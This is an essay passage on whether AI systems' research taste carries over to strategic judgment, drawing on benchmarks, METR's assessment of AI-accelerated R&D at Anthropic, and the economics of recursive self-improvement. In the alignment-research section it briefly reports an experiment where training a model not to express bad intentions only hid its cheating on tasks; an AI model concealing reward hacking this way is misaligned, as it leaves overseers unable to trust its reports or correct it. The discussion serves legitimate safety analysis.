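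Even if skill at research and skill at policy are substantially correlated, the best researchers can be much less exceptional at policy. With a correlation of 0.5, the best researcher in a thousand would, on average, be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean at policy, or roughly the best person in sixteen. That person would make a capable adviser but not an outstanding one.

Training a larger model on more data is like recruiting an abler person, and would probably improve both taste and judgment. Fine-tuning a small model to pick winning ideas, as Mule and colleagues did, is more like sending someone on a course. How much a model's judgment improves along with its taste may therefore depend on how it acquired the taste.

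Political forecasting tests whether expert knowledge produces good judgment when feedback is poor. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on two decades of forecasts and found that political experts did no better than newspaper readers. Style of thinking mattered more than expertise, and forecasters who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one. This is some evidence that good judgment is a general skill, though expertise doesn't guarantee it.

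Later research has been more encouraging. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports that broader ways of thinking about a problem, teamwork and systematic revision of beliefs have all shown promise for improving foresight. In Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, some amateurs were consistently accurate, and training helped. But the tournament questions had clear answers that arrived fairly soon, so forecasters got the kind of feedback that also helps researchers develop taste but that a minister's adviser rarely gets.

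### Whether AI abilities rise together

AI models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, compared with 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes earlier studies that found average correlations between tests of 0.56 and 0.73.

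These figures probably overstate the link between skills. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, which makes correlations high even if the skills are barely related. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analysed 56 exam subjects and found that general ability explained model rankings well in most of them. In college mathematics, however, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.44 with the general ranking.

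Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single dimension captured about half of the variation in benchmark scores, and it considers two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but the abilities improve at the same time because customers want them all. The result is what one would expect in either world.

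The next dimension mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from others. The Claude models were relatively good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world. It gives more weight to developers' heavy investment in specialised training data, although developers might invest in such data even if skills transferred well.

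Epoch AI suggests testing the two explanations by checking whether scores on a benchmark of some unusual skill rise with general capability. A skill that developers haven't trained is hard to find, because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. Strategic judgment might be a good candidate if there were a way to score it.

Some tests measure judgment more directly. For *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 502 decisions from the records of AI agents doing software engineering and machine-learning research. They showed a model the work up to each decision and asked which of two directions would work out better, including in cases where the agent was about to take one it later abandoned. The agents' later results showed which direction was better. Guessing would score 25 per cent, as in Mule and colleagues' test.

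The best of 14 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7 per cent. Decisions in which an agent had gone the wrong way and later corrected itself were harder than those that compared two separate attempts. The models averaged 62 per cent when a decisive fact was already visible, but only 21 per cent, no better than guessing, when the evidence would appear only after a completed check or substantial further work. Pan and colleagues tested two models with different amounts of reasoning, and longer reasoning did not improve their scores.

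The models did worst on decisions where the evidence arrives long after the choice, and most strategic decisions are of this kind. Some of their errors may not reflect poor judgment, because the benchmark marks a sensible choice wrong if it turns out badly. Two human reviewers agreed with nearly all the recorded answers they judged, but they had already seen how the work turned out.

Pan and colleagues also trained a mid-sized model on some of the engineering decisions. Its score on decisions from engineering tasks it hadn't seen rose from 30 to 48 per cent. This is what we would expect if the decisions draw on a shared skill, but the researchers report transfer only within software engineering. Testing the trained model on their research decisions would have given some evidence of how far the skill extends.

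Csaszar and colleagues tested judgment outside research by asking models and people to compare pairs of technology projects and predict which would raise more money. The 30 projects were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The people were 346 managers from an online panel and three investors with business degrees. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, put 79 per cent of the pairs in the right order, compared with about 60 per cent for the best human forecaster.

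Across 19 models, those that forecast better tended to score higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, but their forecasting was not clearly related to their scores on a coding benchmark. General improvements in reasoning may therefore help strategic judgment more than the gains in coding that speed up implementation. But the analysis was exploratory and didn't measure research taste, and *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found no dependable link between reasoning and forecasting in science.

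The Kickstarter result also suggests that AI can develop judgment outside research before it matches experts' research taste. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and at the end of that year GPT-5.2 still needed about three and a half times as much experiment compute as the best expert on TasteVal. The comparison is loose, because the managers were a much weaker standard than TasteVal's experts. Models trained on what the public writes may also be well suited to predicting how the public will spend its money.

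Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is easy for strategy. The models received standardised descriptions, the results came quickly, and no competitor reacted to a prediction. They want future tests to include rivals who respond, longer delays, and outcomes that depend partly on how well the decision-maker carries out the plan. An adviser's job differs most from a researcher's under those conditions, and the models' success on Kickstarter gives little indication of how they would perform there.

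### Alignment research as the intermediate case

Alignment research includes both kinds of decisions, so it may show where research taste stops carrying over. Carlsmith divides research into number-go-up work, normal science and conceptual research, and alignment research can be divided the same way.

- In number-go-up work, researchers might try to lower the rate at which a model cheats on its tasks.
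- In normal science, they might ask whether training a model not to express bad intentions stops the cheating or only hides it. One experiment he cites found that it hid the cheating.
- In conceptual research, they might have to decide whether all the evidence about a powerful model adds up to a good case that it is safe.

The last decision is similar to the adviser's. People have to make it before they can find out whether they were right, and they may get only one chance.

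Carlsmith argues that normal science succeeds because researchers can correct their errors, using experiments to constrain their ideas and mathematics to check their reasoning. Fields tend to be weaker where these checks are limited or missing. Neuroscientists have limited access to the living brain, for example, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. Policymakers often can't run them either, and people also disagree about what policy should achieve.

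Carlsmith's categories describe how people evaluate research, not which mental skills it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith wouldn't class it as conceptual research, because physicists could check it with mathematics and experiments. This matters for the third premise because an AI system might learn to think well about concepts in physics, where it gets corrections, and then use the same skill in philosophy or policy, where it doesn't. Carlsmith finds leading models better at philosophy than most bright undergraduates. He also thinks conceptual research could be easier to automate than empirical science because it doesn't have to wait for experiments.

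Researchers can partly test whether research taste carries over to judgment outside research. Carlsmith suggests training a model on problems of one difficulty and testing it on harder ones that people can still score, as evidence of how it would do on problems that are harder still. AI systems that were good at empirical research could run many such tests. They could also withhold recent events from a model's training data and score its forecasts of them, or test how well it predicts the future of a simulated society. Skill at experiments would then help researchers build ways to teach and check judgment.

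Baig and colleagues are less sure. Replying to readers of their study, they said it was uncertain whether taste on problems with clear scores would carry over to problems without them, even within AI research. They also suspect that models would already be much stronger if improving on one hard-to-verify benchmark reliably improved results on the others. Models' results also differ between TasteVal and TASTE, and between designing studies and choosing questions in political science, which gives some reason to doubt that taste transfers.

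Another possible reply to the premise is that AI capabilities research is easier to automate than alignment research or policy. Its mistakes usually do less harm. A company can retry a failed training run, but it might not get a second chance after a mistake in a safety case. Capabilities research also needs mostly the kind of taste used in normal science, so an AI system could have all of that taste without being good at decisions that nobody can test in time.

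Carlsmith also says companies might reach the harder fields by training models on clear metrics until their general ability carries over. That would confirm the idea of a shared skill but not the argument built on it, because the skill might carry over only in systems much more powerful than those that had already automated AI research.

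## How far research automation could run ahead of judgment

If research taste carries over only weakly to other matters, AI systems could transform AI research while their advice on everything else stayed mediocre. How much this lead in research ability matters depends on when it begins, how long it lasts, and what people have to decide in the meantime. The argument covers only full automation, but AI companies already hand over much of their research work to AI, and partial automation could also create a lead.

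### When people choose the problems and AI does the rest

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic answers the objection that Claude can't drive AI progress while people still choose the problems. It argues that most progress is incremental and that setting directions takes only a single-digit percentage of the work. If Claude does the rest, each researcher can direct far more projects, so Anthropic expects compounding acceleration even if Claude never acquires good taste. It also thinks taste may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny.

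The acceleration can't compound indefinitely if people keep their share of the work. Under Amdahl's law, if choosing directions takes 5 per cent of the labour and stays with people, AI can make research labour as a whole at most 20 times as productive. Going further requires shrinking the human share, and eventually handing decisions of taste to AI. Twenty times as many projects would also need more hardware or smaller experiments. Anthropic's staff already can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and they now have far more ideas than the company can pursue, which makes choosing well among them more valuable.

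Anthropic acknowledges that more computing power and data might not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case progress might stall until someone finds a new kind of model. Anthropic doesn't expect this, because every ability it can measure has kept improving along the same curve. This evidence is weaker for taste than for coding, because problem selection is the ability researchers have had the most trouble measuring.

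Even a capped speed-up could be large enough to matter. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly because its argument left out the possibility that AI R&D could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

### How much the companies have handed over

Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its research in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend and forecast that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the forecast in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which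 AI systems build their own successors). The forecast rests on a few months of one company's ratings of itself, and the work Claude took over first was probably the easiest to hand over.

OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

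Two of OpenAI's other figures suggest that agents still depend heavily on people. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, though a short plan can still decide the outcome. Scientists elsewhere seem to divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic studied about 207,000 research sessions with Claude and found that researchers spend 7.1 per cent of their time on ideas and hypotheses, but only 2.1 per cent of sessions with its coding agent were for that purpose, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*. The scientists may find Claude poor at this work, or they may want to keep the most interesting part of the job.

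All of these figures come from the companies themselves. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology complained in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on automated AI R&D depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores, staffing and computing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they tentatively attribute about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

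The speed-up came mostly from AI systems assisting people. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. If the estimate is right, partial automation has roughly doubled the pace of progress at one company while people still directed the research. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year, according to Mowshowitz.

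But Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR also acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

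The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers. METR may therefore have measured a doubling in the skills that developers can train by scoring attempts, and its estimate is little evidence of whether Claude's judgment on other matters improved any faster.

### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

AI can speed up a company's research without making progress accelerate on its own. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or hardware. Better algorithms produce more capable AI from the same computing power, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort finds better algorithms. This loop sustains the acceleration only if each improvement in algorithms leads to a larger one.

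They calculate the threshold using the Epoch Capabilities Index. Past data suggest that gaining one point on the index takes roughly 15 per cent more efficient algorithms. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling about once a year, so the economists assume that efficiency keeps growing at a steady rate only if effort grows equally fast. To meet the threshold, each additional point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15 per cent.

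Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since said that AI makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. They also expect the gain per point to keep rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

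This estimate is compatible with METR's. A return of 9 per cent is 0.6 of the 15 per cent needed. If growth in staff and hardware alone would bring one unit of progress a year, feedback would add 0.6 of a unit, that extra progress would add another 0.36, and so on, approaching a total of 2.5. With these numbers, AI progress could eventually be two and a half times as fast while staff and hardware kept growing, but it would slow again once they stopped.

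Newer reports from Anthropic's staff suggest a stronger loop, though they are hard to trust. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. If the two models were five points apart or less, a real doubling of research effort would pass the 15 per cent threshold. But METR estimated that progress was only about twice as fast, so most of the claimed twelvefold gain either wasn't real or didn't lead to better models. Overconfidence could explain the difference, as could a shortage of experiment compute or of good decisions about how to use it.

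Cunningham and colleagues also separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the "broad" ones that most other work needs. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into research, so AI systems could in principle keep getting better at improving their own algorithms while their broader abilities lagged. That would be a version of the lead that this argument denies. The economists consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

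A narrow acceleration might not last, however. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient would cut the total computing power needed by 45 per cent, and even eliminating it would cut the total only by half. The economists call such a burst a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing a new kind of model. Researchers also rely most on taste in that second kind of work. If AI systems can't acquire taste, a spurt could end with people and AI systems working on the same hard problems at about the old speed.

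### How long a lead would last

Suppose AI systems become able to automate research when their strategic judgment is a quarter as good as it needs to be. Nobody has a unit for measuring judgment, so "a quarter as good" is only a stand-in. Closing that gap would take two doublings, and TasteVal gives some idea of how long each might take if judgment improved as fast as experimental taste has.

| Doubling time | Time to close a fourfold gap | AI progress in that time, at twice the old pace |
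|---|---|---|
| 3 months, the rate since December 2025 | 6 months | 1 year |
| 5 months, the slow end of that estimate | 10 months | 1 year 8 months |
| 14 months, the rate before December 2025 | 28 months | 4 years 8 months |

These figures assume that the judgment people need stays the same, but more powerful AI systems will probably raise harder questions. If research ability doubles every 3 months and judgment every 14, after a year research ability will be 16 times better and judgment 1.8 times better. If they started level, research ability would then be about nine times ahead, and the gap would keep growing.

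Even a six-month lead is long compared with the speed of research. A team of agents like those in Anthropic's August study, trying about 150 methods every two days, would run about 13,500 experiments in that time. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. At that rate, a six-month lead would cover four or five new models and a 28-month lead about twenty. For each one, people would have to decide without good advice from AI whether to use it inside the company, let it work unsupervised or release it. A legislature might not pass a single law on the subject in six months.

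### Having judgment and being trusted for it

AI systems could also reach good judgment some time before anyone knew it. This delay is short for research decisions. With small models, a lab could compare two advisers' suggestions about 100 times in a few days, enough that luck would matter little. A minister who could score one piece of advice a month would need more than eight years to score 100.

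Human experts already face this delay when they judge AI companies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later, by which time Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models. Anthropic had set the threshold itself and METR had unusual access to internal data, yet METR still couldn't say for certain whether the models had crossed it. The delay seems to have done little harm, but a similar delay over a more dangerous model could do a lot.

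Suppose an AI system had given the same warning in July. Anthropic suggests that future systems might be wise enough to halt their own development if they can't solve the alignment problem. People would need a reason to believe the system before accepting such a halt, which could delay the company's progress by months and lose it billions in revenue. Good reasoning that people can check would help, as would a record of accurate forecasts. But such records mostly cover questions that people can settle soon, and the most important warnings may concern events that haven't happened before.

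Companies could also trust AI judgment too early. A company whose AI system had chosen good experiments for a year might start to follow its advice on releases and safety. If taste in experiments doesn't carry over to those decisions, the system's record would be weak evidence that its advice is good. This may be the more likely mistake, since the company would see the good experiments every day and might not see the bad advice fail for years.

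### Three possible leads

How large the lead becomes depends on whether full automation needs taste and, if so, whether taste carries over.

If fully automating research requires taste, and taste is general, AI systems could replace the last human researchers only once they also had good judgment. Full automation would then have little or no lead over judgment. Partial automation would still run ahead of judgment, and by METR's estimate it already does at Anthropic. People would choose the research directions during that period and could slow the work down, but they would have to rely on their own judgment to do so. Even after AI judgment caught up, it might take years to establish that the systems' advice deserved trust.

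If full automation needs taste but taste is narrow, developers could train it on research results without improving judgment much. Research automation would then stay ahead until judgment improved by other means. At TasteVal's rates, closing a fourfold gap would take between six months and a little over two years, but it could take much longer if judgment improved more slowly than taste has. Developers could shorten the lead by training on examples of good decisions outside research, but someone would have to start collecting them well before research automation was complete. AI progress would be fastest in this case because the systems would choose their experiments well, so each month of the lead would involve more decisions than a month does today.

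If volume can replace taste, AI systems could automate research without taste or judgment, and doing so would not in itself improve their judgment. This could give automation its earliest and longest lead over judgment. The lead would also be the most uneven, with gains concentrated where a metric is sound. If the metrics ran out, the acceleration would prove temporary, and people would still be needed for the rest of the work. Cunningham and colleagues describe one way it might continue. A system searching only for better benchmark scores might find a method of learning from very few examples, which could improve its judgment as well as its research.
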